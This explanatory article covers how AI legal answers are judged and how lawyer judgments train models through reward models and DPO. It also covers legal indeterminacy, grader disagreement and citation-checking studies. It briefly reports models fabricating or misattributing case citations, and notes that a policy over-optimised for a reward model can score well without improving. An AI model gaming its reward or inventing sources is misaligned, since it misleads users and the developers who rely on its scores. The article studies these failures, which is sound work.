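# Checking AI legal reasoning and training models on answers judged by lawyers

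## What makes a legal answer correct, and what is a reward model?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now write legal research, contract drafts and advice for people with legal problems. Developers need to know how good that writing is to compare systems and train new ones. Many legal questions, unlike arithmetic problems, have no answer key because competent lawyers disagree about them, so developers ask lawyers to judge the answers, or use other AI models that imitate the lawyers. They then use the same judgments to train models. Understanding this process requires some law (what a legal answer consists of and how it goes wrong) and a little machine learning.

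### The parts of a legal answer

Law students learn to set out an answer in four steps: issue, rule, application and conclusion, or IRAC for short. In *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning*, Linna and Linna (2025) define the issue as the legal question that the facts raise, and the rule as the statute or case law that governs it. Application means working out what the rule implies for these particular facts, which they call the heart of legal interpretation. The conclusion states the outcome. They use IRAC only to arrange material, and they point out that it has no step for establishing the facts, which someone still has to do. When the evidence doesn't settle a fact, courts fall back on the burden of proof, which determines which side loses.

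People who build tests for legal AI have largely adopted the same outline. LegalBench, a broad set of legal reasoning tasks from 2023, has six categories. *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* (2025) lists them as issue-spotting, rule-recall, rule-application, rule-conclusion, interpretation and rhetorical understanding. In a rule-conclusion task, the model gives only the outcome, while in a rule-application task it explains how the rule leads to that outcome. *Mining Legal Arguments in U.S. Corporate Case Law* (2026) reports that more specialised tests apply IRAC, or something close to it, to patent decisions and tax penalties.

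The rule in an answer needs authority, meaning a legal source that supports it. Statutes are one kind of authority, and they are ranked. A constitution prevails over an ordinary statute, and a statute over a decree. Court decisions are another kind. In common law countries such as the United States and England, earlier decisions can bind later courts, though Linna and Linna stress that how strictly this applies varies by place, for instance on whether a supreme court must follow its own past rulings. Continental European systems have no formal rule of binding precedent, but a consistent line of decisions from the higher courts still carries great weight. In a binding decision, only the reasoning needed to reach the result (the *ratio decidendi*) is binding. The judge's other remarks (*obiter dicta*) can persuade a later court but do not oblige it.

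Whether a legal answer is correct depends on place and date. Strictly, "jurisdiction" means a court's power to hear a case, and a court that has it may still have to apply another country's law. Lawyers also use the word loosely for a territory with its own legal system, such as Texas or Finland. Generally, the law in force when events happened governs them, so an answer can quote a current statute accurately and still be wrong about a dispute from five years ago.

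Stating the law, applying it and advising a client are different tasks. A statement of law gives a rule and could appear in a textbook. Applying the law means taking a view on one set of facts. Advice also considers the client's circumstances, such as how much money is at stake, how much risk the client will accept and what can still be done this week. *Evaluating the Role of Large Language Models in Legal Practice in India* (2025) treats advice as a separate task from research, drafting and reasoning. A lawyer may tell a client that a point of law is unsettled, and often should, whereas a judge must decide the case however unclear the law is.

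### An example: notice of a defect

Suppose a contract for the sale of a steel tank requires the buyer to give "written notice within 14 days of discovering the defect" but doesn't define any of those words. The buyer sees rust on day 1, an engineer confirms on day 10 that the tank is defective, and the buyer texts the seller about it on day 20. Whether the buyer complied depends on when they "discovered" the defect and whether a text message counts as "written".

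| | A text message is "written" | A text message is not "written" |
|---|---|---|
| **Discovery on day 1** (deadline day 15) | Too late: 19 days | Too late, and not in writing |
| **Discovery on day 10** (deadline day 24) | Valid: 10 days | Not valid, though a letter could still arrive in time |

The buyer has to win both points and the seller needs only one.

Each side can draw on real statutes to argue about the meaning of "discovering". The Kansas Office of Revisor of Statutes' *Notice; knowledge*, a section of the state's commercial code, ties "discover" to actual knowledge rather than reason to know. That favours day 10 if the rust gave the buyer only reason to suspect a problem. The seller will reply that the buyer saw the rust itself, and that the engineer merely confirmed what was already visible. Another section of the code, *Effect of acceptance; notice of breach*, starts the clock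 when a buyer "discovers or should have discovered" a breach. The contract doesn't include "or should have discovered", and the buyer can argue that the parties would have added those words if they had wanted the wider test. Both arguments work by analogy, since the Kansas definition explains the code's own terms, not the wording of every private contract.

The word "written" is no easier to interpret. In the Supreme Court of Texas' *James Construction Group, LLC and Primoris Services Corporation v. Westlake Chemical Corporation*, an owner had told a contractor at a meeting to take part of its workforce off a building project. The contract required three notices, all in writing, but the owner sent no written notice of termination. A jury found that the owner had substantially complied anyway and awarded it about 1.05 million dollars for the cost of changing contractors. The court agreed that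 substantial compliance with a notice clause is generally enough in Texas, but it held that a clause requiring written notice needs a writing of some kind, and it took the award away. The court did not decide whether a text message would have been enough, as ACP Pubs' trade press commentary *Do I have to send them notice?* points out.

A Michigan appeal court came closer to the question. According to the State Bar of Michigan's summary of the decision, *Yaldo v. Hoover Ten, LLC* (2021), the sellers of some land claimed that the buyer had ended the contract by text message. The court thought it "questionable" that a text could serve as written notice. But it decided the case on other grounds, finding the message ambiguous and the evidence of the buyer's intentions all on one side, so a lawyer for the tank buyer would call the remark *obiter*. The same lawyer would cite Michigan's electronic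 transactions act. Under that act, as the State Bar of Michigan explains in an article on online contracts, a record does not lose its legal effect solely because it is electronic. That helps but doesn't settle what these parties meant by "written". Another rule in the uniform act behind such statutes is less helpful than it looks, because it covers cases where "a law" requires writing, as quoted in TexasLawHelp's *Electronic Transactions When Email Becomes a Contract*, and here the requirement comes from a contract.

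A competent lawyer could therefore defend either result, provided the answer addressed both disputed words and relied on real legal authority from the right jurisdiction.

### How a legal answer fails

An answer to the buyer's question can go wrong in at least seven ways.

- Fabricated citation: the answer refers to a case, statute or quotation that does not exist, say an invented Texas ruling that text messages count as writing. Linna and Linna recall that lawyers were caught out like this soon after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, most famously in the New York case *Mata v. Avianca*.
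- Unsupported citation: the source is real but does not support the claim. An answer that cited the Texas construction case as proof that a text message is enough would fail here, and a search confirming that the case exists would not reveal the error.
- Outdated or foreign law: the rule was good law at another time or is good law in another place. The Michigan remark does not bind a court in Texas.
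- Missed issue: the answer counts the days with care and never asks whether a text message is "written". Graders in *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (2025), a Korean project, mark separately whether an answer mentions an issue and whether it reaches the correct conclusion on it, which keeps silence apart from error.
- Bad application: the answer quotes the clause correctly, then picks day 10 without explaining why the rust on day 1 does not count.
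- Right result for the wrong reasons: the answer concludes that the notice failed because the 14 days ran from delivery. A court might well agree that the notice failed, but the clause has nothing to do with delivery.
- Poor practical judgment: the buyer asks on day 21, and the answer discusses case law on text messages at length without telling the buyer to send a letter before day 24. The letter costs almost nothing and removes one of the two disputes.

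Checking only the final result would miss several of these. *LexReward* (Cai, Dai and colleagues, 2026) makes the same criticism of scoring legal models by whether the last line is correct, since a model can get there through incomplete reasoning or with the wrong statute. Models can also be much better at knowing a rule than at applying it. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) reports that models taking the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber averaged 72% on factual correctness but stayed below 40% on accuracy in legal reasoning. These scores come from 2025 models and are weak evidence about current ones, but the gap is a good reason to grade the two abilities separately.

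### How judgments become training

Suppose the model being trained, called the policy, writes two answers to the buyer's question. Answer A explains both disputed words and recommends a letter, while answer B only declares the notice valid. If a lawyer reads both and picks A, that choice is a pairwise comparison.

The lawyer could instead score each answer against a rubric, a list of criteria usually written for that question. A rubric here might give three points for seeing that "discovering" has two readings, two for raising the text message and one for recommending the letter, and subtract two for citing an invented case. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) reproduces similar rubric instructions, with weights for essential, important and optional criteria and negative weights for common pitfalls.

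An AI grader can do either job. It is a language model that receives the question, the answers and instructions on how to judge them, and returns a verdict or a score. Much of its appeal is its low price. According to Lambert, as of 2026 a human preference judgment costs a dollar or more, and one from an AI model costs less than a cent.

Training consumes far more verdicts than lawyers can supply, because the policy keeps writing new answers and each of them needs a score. Developers therefore train a reward model to predict what the judges would have preferred. It is usually a language model with a small addition that makes it put out a single number, the reward, in place of text. The standard way of fitting that number to pairwise comparisons is the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians had been using since 1952. If the reward model gives answer A the reward $r_A$ and answer B the reward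 $r_B$, the predicted probability that a judge prefers A is

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

The right-hand side is the logistic function, which turns any difference between the two rewards into a probability between 0 and 1. If A has a reward of 1.5 and B has 0.5, the difference is 1 and the probability is 1 / (1 + 0.368), or about 0.73, so A should win roughly 73 comparisons in 100. Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5. Because only the difference matters, rewards of 101.5 and 100.5 would lead to the same prediction as 1.5 and 0.5, and a single reward can't be read as a mark out of ten.

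The rewards start out more or less arbitrary, and during training the computer adjusts the reward model to make the judges' actual choices more probable. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the judge's choice. If the lawyer picked A, as predicted, the penalty is about 0.31. If the lawyer had picked B, the penalty would be about 1.31, and the adjustment would push the two rewards closer together. Nothing in the calculation refers to the law, so the reward measures what the judges tended to prefer and tracks legal quality only as far as their preferences did.

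Reinforcement learning then uses the reward model to train the policy. The policy writes answers to a batch of questions, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm changes the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The cycle repeats over many batches, often thousands. Developers commonly subtract a penalty from the reward when the policy drifts too far from a frozen earlier copy. The reward only approximates what developers want, as Lambert explains, and a policy optimized too hard for it can score well without getting better.

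Direct preference optimisation (DPO) serves the same purpose without a separate reward model. It uses the same pairs of better and worse answers and the same logistic formula, but replaces the reward with a measure of how much more probable an answer is under the policy than under the frozen copy. Training raises this measure for the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. Cai and colleagues have used both methods on Chinese legal models.

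Mathematical answers are simpler to check. One of Lambert's examples is the sum of all prime numbers below 20. A short program extracts the final answer from the model's text, compares it with 77 and returns a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For computer code, the program runs the model's solution against tests with known results, so it can accept many different correct solutions. This is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and most such setups need neither a judge nor a reward model. In the tank dispute, such a program could confirm that day 20 comes 19 days after day 1 and 10 days after day 10. But it has no stored value to compare with the policy's reading of "discovering", so the reward for that part of the answer has to come from somebody's judgment of how well the reading is argued.

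## Why do many legal questions have no answer key?

The question about the tank contract has no answer key because the law leaves the meaning of "discovering" open. Other legal questions lack one for different reasons. The parties may settle, so nobody learns what the court would have decided. The question may omit the place or date, which determine what law applies. Advice and contract drafts can be better or worse without being right or wrong. The remedy depends on the cause. A developer can add a missing date to a question, but can't find out how a court would have decided a case that settled.

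### Where rules run out

The English legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart gave the best-known account of how law leaves an answer open, in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958). He imagined a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly covers a car, but it's unclear whether it covers a bicycle, roller skates or an airplane. Hart held that a general word must have a "core of settled meaning", or people could not use it to communicate. The word also has a "penumbra" of debatable cases, which share some features with the standard case and lack others. A judge cannot deduce the answer to a penumbral case from the rule, so somebody has to decide whether the word covers it and take responsibility for the consequences.

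Hart later called this feature of rules "open texture". In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of the 1961 book *The Concept of Law*, he gave two reasons why better drafting can't remove it. Lawmakers can't foresee every combination of facts, so they haven't fully decided what they want. A council that bans vehicles because it prefers quiet to cars hasn't decided whether quiet matters more than a child's electric toy car if nobody thought of toy cars. Rules of interpretation reduce the doubt but can't end it, because they too contain general words. Hart didn't think this made the judge's choice arbitrary, because the judge compares the new case with the plain one and must be able to defend the resemblance as legally relevant and close enough.

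On this account, an answer key can give one answer for the car, and a lawyer who disagrees is wrong. One answer for the toy car would only record the key writer's choice, so a fairer key would list the answers a lawyer could defend and the objections each defence has to meet. The tank dispute contains both kinds of question. If the buyer had waited until day 40 to text the seller, the notice would have been late on either reading of "discovering".

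The American scholar Lon Fuller, in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law* (1958), disputed Hart's claim that a rule's wording settles a core of clear cases. His example was a truck in perfect working order that serves as a memorial in a park where vehicles are banned. People would ordinarily call the truck a vehicle, but *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) explains that Fuller thought nobody could tell whether the rule excluded it without asking what the rule was for. If Fuller was right, nobody can compile an answer key from the wording of rules alone, even for questions that look easy.

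The American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued that even a hard case has, in principle, a right answer that proper interpretation can discover, as *Label Indeterminacy in AI & Law* (Steging and Zbiegień, 2025) summarises his view. He therefore rejected the idea that judges in such cases choose between open alternatives. A favourite example was *Riggs v. Palmer*, an 1889 New York case in which a man murdered his grandfather and then claimed his inheritance under the will. The statute on wills had no exception for murderers, but the court refused his claim on the principle that nobody should profit from their own wrong. Dworkin considered such principles part of the law, so judges can still decide a case by law when the rules don't settle it.

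If Dworkin was right, every legal question has a correct answer, including whether a text message is "written", and when two lawyers disagree at least one of them is mistaken. But finding that answer takes the same contested interpretation that the lawyers were disagreeing about. In practice, an answer key would contain somebody's best attempt, which a better argument could correct. A majority vote among lawyers would be evidence for an answer but wouldn't make it right.

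The American legal realists of the 1930s doubted that rules decide cases as much as judges' opinions suggest. Steging and Zbiegień trace the broader claim that law is indeterminate to the realists' attack on formalism, which in its crudest version treats judging as deduction from rules. Koref, Held and colleagues (2025), in *Mining Legal Arguments to Study Judicial Formalism*, give a simple example of how much can depend on the judge. A statute gives 15 days to appeal, and a party files on day 16 because its lawyer was in hospital. A formalist judge dismisses the appeal because the statute contains no exception. A less formalist judge accepts it, citing access to justice and the purpose of the deadline. The judges disagree even though the 15-day limit is clear. The lenient decision can also have a legal basis, since the Czech Constitutional Court has repeatedly treated excessive formalism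 that leads to extreme injustice as a violation of fundamental rights.

Scholars in critical legal studies, a later movement, went further and described law as a political practice whose outcomes reflect existing power. A realist's answer key would have to name a court, and each answer would predict what that court would do. A critical legal scholar would add that the key reflects the politics of the people who wrote it, and that having more lawyers with the same outlook check it wouldn't change that.

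Hart credited the realists with showing what courts actually do, but thought they exaggerated. Pomona College's course notes on the 1958 article reply that some applications of a law can be unclear without most of them being unclear, and that most laws apply clearly enough for people to follow them. This is a good reply about law in general, but it is weaker for the questions that reach lawyers, because few people pay for advice on clear cases, such as whether a car is a vehicle.

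### Outcomes that nobody will ever know

Steging and Zbiegień use the term "label indeterminacy" for a separate problem with data. A label is the recorded answer attached to a training example. It is indeterminate when someone's intervention prevented the outcome the developer wants to know. If a judge refuses bail, nobody finds out whether the defendant would have returned to court, and a model that treats such records as true outcomes learns to copy detention decisions. A settlement also leaves the court's answer unknown, even when the law is clear. Excluding settled cases creates selection bias, because the disputes that reach judgment aren't a random sample, but including them requires guessing how they would have ended.

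Appeals create the same difficulty, which Steging and Zbiegień studied at the European Court of Human Rights. A Chamber of seven judges first hears most cases and decides by majority. A few go on to the Grand Chamber, whose 17 judges make the final decision. The researchers collected 5,902 Chamber cases and 191 Grand Chamber cases on the right to a fair trial, and treated only the Grand Chamber's rulings as ground truth. They then tried nine ways of estimating how the Grand Chamber would have ruled on cases it never heard.

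Several of these methods use the judges' split votes. Suppose four of seven judges found a violation. The usual practice is to label the case a violation. Another method labels a case a violation if even one judge found one, and a third labels it "no violation" if even one judge voted against. Averaging the votes gives a label of 4/7, or about 0.57. Another method discards the case because the judges were not unanimous.

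The choice affected what the models learned. Steging and Zbiegień scored them on a scale where 0 is no better than guessing and 100 is perfect. On 34 later Grand Chamber cases, models trained on unaltered Chamber results averaged −4.67, and models trained only on Grand Chamber cases averaged 18.74. On later Chamber cases, the first group did better, averaging 14.43 against 0.14. Thirty-four cases are too few to show which method is best, especially as some results varied by 20 points between training sets. More data of the same kind wouldn't show this either, because every method relies on an assumption about rulings the court never made.

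Courts publish many results, but these make a poor answer key because they depend on the facts, the burden of proof and the other side's mistakes as well as the quality of the argument. A lawyer with a hopeless case can argue it very well and still lose. In the Texas construction case, the owner's argument about substantial compliance won before the jury and failed in the state's supreme court, so whether it was labeled a winning argument would depend on which court's result developers used.

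A label that records only the winner also makes a four-to-three decision look the same as a unanimous one. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025) points out that a divided court issues one binding ruling but records its dissents, which later lawyers can use. The best legal advice also often keeps the client out of court. If the tank buyer sends a letter before day 24 and the seller repairs the tank, there will be no judgment to show that the advice was good.

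### Place and date

Some legal questions have a definite answer that depends on the jurisdiction. *Grading Open-Text Legal Answers, from Law School Exams to Trustworthy Rubric Judges* (Nagl, 2026) describes one from examination law. In Germany, examiners who control access to a profession may not mark a defensible, consistently argued solution as wrong, and courts fully review whether they did. US courts defer to the faculty's academic judgment. A student who asks whether a court will overturn a grade because the answer was defensible should therefore get different advice in Germany and the United States.

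The correct answer can depend just as much on the date. The European Union's AI Act classes systems that evaluate learning outcomes as high-risk and requires universities that use them to keep logs. Suppose somebody wrote a test question in June 2026 on whether this duty would apply in January 2027. The correct answer was then yes. A regulation of 8 July 2026 postponed the duty to 2 December 2027, as Nagl reports, so the answer became no. This change came from new legislation, not from Hart's penumbra. An answer key can handle such questions if every entry has a jurisdiction and a date and somebody keeps the key up to date.

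### Better and worse answers

Even where lawyers agree on the conclusion, they may disagree about how good an answer is. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Judgment Calls in Grading Law School Exams*, a law professor observes that exams that get everything right are easy to grade but rare. Most do some things well and others badly, and the grader has to judge how they compare with one another.

German graders also receive a model solution, but Goethe University Frankfurt's *Korrekturleitfaden*, a guide for graders, warns against treating it as an answer key. The model solution often sets out only one possible route, and a well-reasoned answer that takes another can still earn a good grade. The protection for defensible answers doesn't guarantee a high mark. Nagl explains that an examiner may give a defensible but weakly argued solution fewer points than a stronger one. A grader with a list of acceptable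 conclusions would therefore still have most of the grading to do.

Drafting tasks are even less likely to have a single correct answer. Suppose the tank buyer wants a better notice clause in the next contract. One draft says that a text message counts as written notice, which settles the dispute about "written" but not the one about "discovering". Another extends the notice period to 30 days, which would have made day 20 early enough on either reading but leaves the text message in doubt. A third does both, but the seller may refuse to sign it. A draft that starts the notice period at delivery would be plainly worse for the buyer than the original clause, but which of the other three is best depends on how much the buyer wants the deal and what the seller will accept. Hart said something similar about laws that require a "fair rate". Extreme rates are clearly unfair, but between the extremes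 no single answer is correct, only a reasonable compromise between competing interests.

### How far graders disagree

The classic study of how law professors grade the same answers is Klein and Hart's (a different Hart) *The Nature of Essay Grades in Law School* (1968). They put the same one-hour question into the final contracts exams of 16 law schools. The professor at each school sent in five answers, and each professor then graded copies of all 80 on a five-point scale. Nagl counts 17 professors and notes that they had no scoring guide.

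The agreement between single professors, measured by the intraclass correlation, was .58. This statistic would be 1 if every professor gave a particular essay the same grade, and 0 if the grades had nothing to do with which essay it was. Roughly speaking, 58% of the variation in grades came from differences between the essays, and the rest came from the graders and from chance. The average grade across all the professors was far more stable, with a reliability of .96, because individual quirks tend to cancel out. A standard formula connects the two figures. If $r$ is the reliability of one grader, the reliability of the average of $k$ graders is

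$$R_k = \frac{k\,r}{1 + (k-1)\,r}$$

With $r = .58$ and $k = 17$, this gives 9.86 / 10.28, or .96. Sixteen graders would give the same figure after rounding, three would give about .81, and two about .73.

A reliability of .96 means that a second panel of similar professors would rank the essays almost identically, but the ranking may still reflect more than legal skill. Klein and Hart found that the average grade rose with an essay's length (a correlation of .56, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship) and to some extent with the quality of the handwriting (.25). The average grades given by two laymen had a correlation of .63 with the professors' averages. Length may partly reflect how many issues a student found, but handwriting has no similar connection to legal skill. A follow-up, *The Nature and Correlates of Law School Essay Grades* (1970), linked high grades to good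 legal habits, such as concentrating on major issues and arguing both sides while pressing for a conclusion, and to the use of legal jargon.

Klein and Hart read .58 as high agreement, while Nagl cites the same figure as evidence that graders disagree. Both readings have merit, because a single professor's grades are reliable enough to separate strong groups of students from weak ones, but too unreliable to reveal much about the difference between two neighbouring grades.

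In a German experiment, the same exam script could pass or fail depending on who graded it. For *Jede Korrektur eine andere Note* (2024), roughly "every grader, a different grade", Clemens Hufeld gave 15 student scripts from one mock exam to 23 graders. Each graded ten scripts, so every script received 15 or 16 grades on the German scale of 0 to 18 points. The highest and lowest grades for a script were 6.47 points apart on average. Grades for the most disputed script ranged from 4 to 14, and those for the least disputed from 2 to 5. The pass mark is 4 points. Four scripts failed on average, but 27 of their 61 grades were passes.

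Hufeld also calculated that only 42% of grades would fall within one point of a script's average, which served as the best estimate of its true grade. This assumes that grades follow a bell curve with the average spread found in the experiment. The intraclass correlations for the three groups of scripts were .62, .86 and .50, with wide margins of error because each group was small. In BenGER, a later benchmark, three reviewers of German case solutions had a similar intraclass correlation of .63.

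Unsettled law probably explains little of Hufeld's result. The exam tested the basics of administrative law, including how to calculate a filing deadline, after about eight weeks of teaching. Every grader had the model solution but no instructions on how to weigh its parts. Strictness explains some of the spread, since two people who graded the same ten scripts averaged 8.4 and 4.7 points. But graders weren't consistently harsh or lenient, and one of them gave one script its lowest grade and another its highest. Point schemes seem to help. Strecker, Hähnchen and colleagues, including Hufeld, conclude in *KI-Unterstützung und Rohpunkteschemata* (2025) that they make grading more objective.

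Experts who label court decisions for datasets disagree too. Floro, Dhorasoo and colleagues (2026), in *Where Experts Disagree, Models Fail*, showed two legal experts 1,015 pairs, each consisting of a passage from a French judgment and an article of the Civil Code. The experts had to say whether the passage applied the article without naming it. They agreed on 66.6% of the pairs, which sounds better than it is, because two people who answer yes or no at random will agree about half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

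$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each expert says yes. One expert said yes to 50% of the pairs and the other to 67%, so $p_e$ is about .50 and kappa is (.666 − .50) / .50, or .33. A third expert settled the 339 disputed pairs and judged that in 43.4% of them the passage merely described facts or repeated a party's claims. Floro and colleagues connect this with Hart's penumbra, since in a borderline case the judge must examine the facts closely, and the sentence that applies the law can read like a finding of fact.

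### Telling open law from mistakes and vague instructions

The French figures overstate how often experts disagree, because they cover only pairs that a language model had selected as likely matches. When Floro and colleagues drew 100 pairs that the model had rejected, the same two experts agreed on 98. Experts also agree on many other legal questions, and those can have an answer key.

Some disagreement between graders disappears when their instructions improve. Thalken, Stiglitz and colleagues (2023), in *Modeling Legal Reasoning*, had four law students label paragraphs of US Supreme Court opinions as "formal" reasoning, which applies rules mechanically, "grand" reasoning, which also weighs policy and consequences, or neither. Agreement rose after the team introduced a chart that broke the labelling decision into guided questions. It reached .63 on Krippendorff's alpha, which means the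 students still disagreed 37% as much as they would have by chance.

Specialists can also disagree when a task is vague. For *From Dissonance to Insights* (2023), Xu and colleagues asked two human rights lawyers to highlight the facts in 40 European cases that supported the outcome they predicted. Their agreement, measured word by word, had an average kappa of only .24. The researchers thought some of the disagreement might reflect real legal uncertainty, because the drafters of the human rights convention deliberately used abstract terms. But they attributed it mainly to missing context. For instance, the lawyers knew that a case concerned Article 6 but not which of its several parts.

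The tank dispute shows how to separate these causes. Suppose six lawyers are asked whether the buyer's notice "worked", and they split three to three. One of the three who say no mistakenly counted the 14 days from delivery, and will correct this on rereading the clause. One of those who say yes took "worked" to mean that the seller found out about the rust, which the seller did. The question is ambiguous, so the developer can ask instead whether the notice satisfied the contract.

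The other four lawyers counted correctly and answered the intended question. Two accept day 10 and the text message, one thinks the buyer discovered the defect on day 1, and one thinks a text is not "written". The developer can now ask each of them to cite authority and say whether a competent lawyer could defend the opposite view. Having them mark the answer again a month later also helps, since a lawyer who changes sides for no reason was probably guessing. If all four hold their positions, cite real sources and concede that the opposite view is defensible, the legal question is probably open. Dworkin would say some of them are still wrong, but the developer has no further test to show which.

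Instructing the lawyers to count the rust on day 1 as discovery would make them agree on that point. But whoever wrote the instruction would have chosen one side of the legal dispute for them, so their agreement would not be evidence that the choice was right.

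## Which parts of a legal answer can be checked without an expert's opinion?

Software can check much of a legal answer even when lawyers can defend either result. Suppose an answer to the tank buyer's question cites the Texas construction case, quotes a sentence from it and concludes that the text message came too late. Software can look up the case, search it for the quotation and count the days. It is harder for software to decide whether the case supports the sentence that cites it.

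### Whether the source exists

American case citations work like addresses. In "995 F.2d 348", 995 is the volume, F.2d is the series of law reports and 348 is the page. Software extracts this string, looks it up in a database of court decisions, and compares the case name it finds with the name in the answer. The second step matters because a made-up case can have a real address. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, give the example of a citation to "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas" at 995 F.2d 348, where a reader would actually find *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.*

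Liu and colleagues used this check to compare eight versions of ChatGPT released between late 2023 and late 2025. Each version wrote legal documents from the same 92 prompts, producing more than 8,000 citations in total. About 25% of the citations from early GPT-3.5 models failed the check. The rate fell to 1.23% for GPT-4o in mid-2024 but rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1. Later models may do better, but a user can't assume that each version invents fewer cases than the last.

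Models do far worse when a test asks them to supply the right citation from memory. *LegalCiteBench* (Chen and Yin, 2026) tested 21 models without a database, and the best scored below 7 out of 100. Models seem to remember statutes better than cases. *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026) found errors in 66.9% of the models' references to precedents and 14.8% of their references to statutes. These figures include real sources that the models misquoted.

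A failed lookup doesn't prove that a case is fabricated, because free databases are incomplete. Liu and colleagues' test included 132 genuine citations that returned nothing on CourtListener, a free collection of US decisions. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% of them as errors, while GPT-5, which more often checked other sources first, flagged 25.0%. For this reason, *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) records a case missing from CourtListener as unverifiable rather than fabricated. The problem is smaller in Canada, where the free database CanLII has nearly all court decisions since 2001.

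Checking whether a cited case exists takes little effort and is worth doing, since one public tracker lists 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, according to *Commit or Abstain?* (2026). But a successful lookup shows only that the case is real.

### Whether the quotation matches

A program can check a quotation by searching the source for the same words, ignoring differences in spacing and punctuation. *Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026) reproduces an error from a real court filing that such a search would catch. The filing cited *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg* correctly but attributed to it two sentences that the opinion doesn't contain.

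Liu and colleagues tested subtler misquotations by replacing a word or two with synonyms, such as changing "falls within" to "resides within". GPT-5, with tools for searching databases and reading opinions, found 95.2% of the altered quotations. A plain text search would find all of them if it had a clean copy of each opinion, but 19.9% of the opinions that the AI systems retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers.

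A quotation that matches its source may still mislead. Judges repeat the parties' arguments before rejecting them, and they quote statutes before striking them down. An answer could quote the Texas court's general rule on substantial compliance word for word, omit its holding that written notice must be in writing, and still pass the check.

### Whether the source is still good law

Lawyers use a citator to check whether a case is still good law. A citator is a database that links each case to the later decisions citing it and marks those that overruled or criticised it. The two main American ones are Shepard's, from LexisNexis, and KeyCite, from Westlaw. Software can read the marks instantly, but legal editors assign many of them, so it is often looking up an earlier expert judgment. Liu and colleagues note that free databases don't show whether a case is still good law. For statutes, software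 can compare the date of the events with the dates when each version was in force.

A later court may overrule a case on one point and leave the rest standing, so a citator's warning mark doesn't show whether the point the answer relies on is still good law. A missing mark can also mislead. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) describes an answer from LexisNexis's research tool that relied on the "undue burden" test for abortion laws. That test came from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the US Supreme Court overruled in 2022. The answer linked instead to *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, which described the old test and which no court had overturned, so a citator check on the linked case would have found nothing wrong.

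### Whether the source supports the claim

Checking whether sources support a legal answer requires software to compare meanings, because two sentences can share nearly all their words and still state different rules. For *Measuring the Groundedness of Legal Question-Answering Systems* (2024), Trautmann, Ostapuk and colleagues had GPT-4o insert small errors into answers that lawyers had verified. For example, it changed the end of a party's duty to preserve evidence from when the party no longer expects litigation to when the party files a motion to dismiss. Software that measured how closely the sentences resembled the sources did no better than chance at telling good answers from altered ones. The best method, which used a language model to split each answer into separate claims and compare them with the sources, was right 77.5% of the time.

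Verma tested newer models on real citations from court opinions and legal briefs. Each model received a passage with one citation marked, along with the text of the cited page, and had to say whether the page supported the passage. Verma created errors that were increasingly hard to detect. Some citations pointed to an unrelated case, some to another case cited in the same opinion, and some to the right case but the wrong page. The table shows the results for four of the 14 model setups on court opinions.

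| Model | Unrelated case caught | Nearby case caught | Wrong page caught | Valid citations wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.8% | 91.6% | 60.6% | 34.9% |
| GPT-5.4 with extended reasoning | 99.8% | 90.3% | 59.8% | 13.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.7% | 88.5% | 56.3% | 11.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.2% | 81.2% | 36.5% | 4.1% |

When models accepted a wrong page, it was usually because the page discussed the right topic. GPT-4o caught the most wrong pages, but it also rejected a third of the valid citations. If five of a brief's 100 citations pointed to the wrong page, GPT-5.4, at its measured rates, would catch three of them and wrongly flag about 12 of the other 95. A lawyer would have to read about 15 pages to find three errors, and two would remain. When explicitly told to check the cited page, the models caught more errors but also raised more false alarms.

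Some of the "wrong" pages may have supported the claim, because Verma changed the page numbers automatically. Three legal analysts who reviewed a small sample agreed with the labels 88% of the time for court opinions and 84% for briefs. So the models probably did somewhat better than their scores in the table indicate.

Liu and colleagues found the same trade-off between missed errors and false alarms. Their GPT-5 system caught 84.4% of citation errors across all types, but about 59% of its warnings were false. Claude Code with Opus 4.8 caught 62.8% of the errors, and about 24% of its warnings were false.

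A source may state the claimed rule and still be the wrong authority for the question. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that evaluators should ask whether a source supports a claim for the relevant jurisdiction, date and stage of the case. A program that only compares an answer with the retrieved documents can't check this. If the search returned a Michigan case for a Texas question, an accurate summary of that case would pass.

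### Error rates in legal research tools

Most legal research tools use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches a legal database and gives the results to a language model, which writes the answer. Sellers promoted this as a cure for hallucination. Magesh and colleagues tested this claim in a preregistered study. They registered their questions and methods in advance, so they couldn't pick questions that the tools happened to fail.

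The researchers counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or wrongly claimed that a source supported a statement. They counted refusals as incomplete, along with correct answers that had no citations. LexisNexis's promise of "hallucination-free" linked citations relied on a narrower definition, and was true only in the sense that the links led to real documents. When the researchers asked for notable opinions by Luther A. Wilgarten, a judge who never existed, the LexisNexis tool cited a real case in which somebody else had written the opinion.

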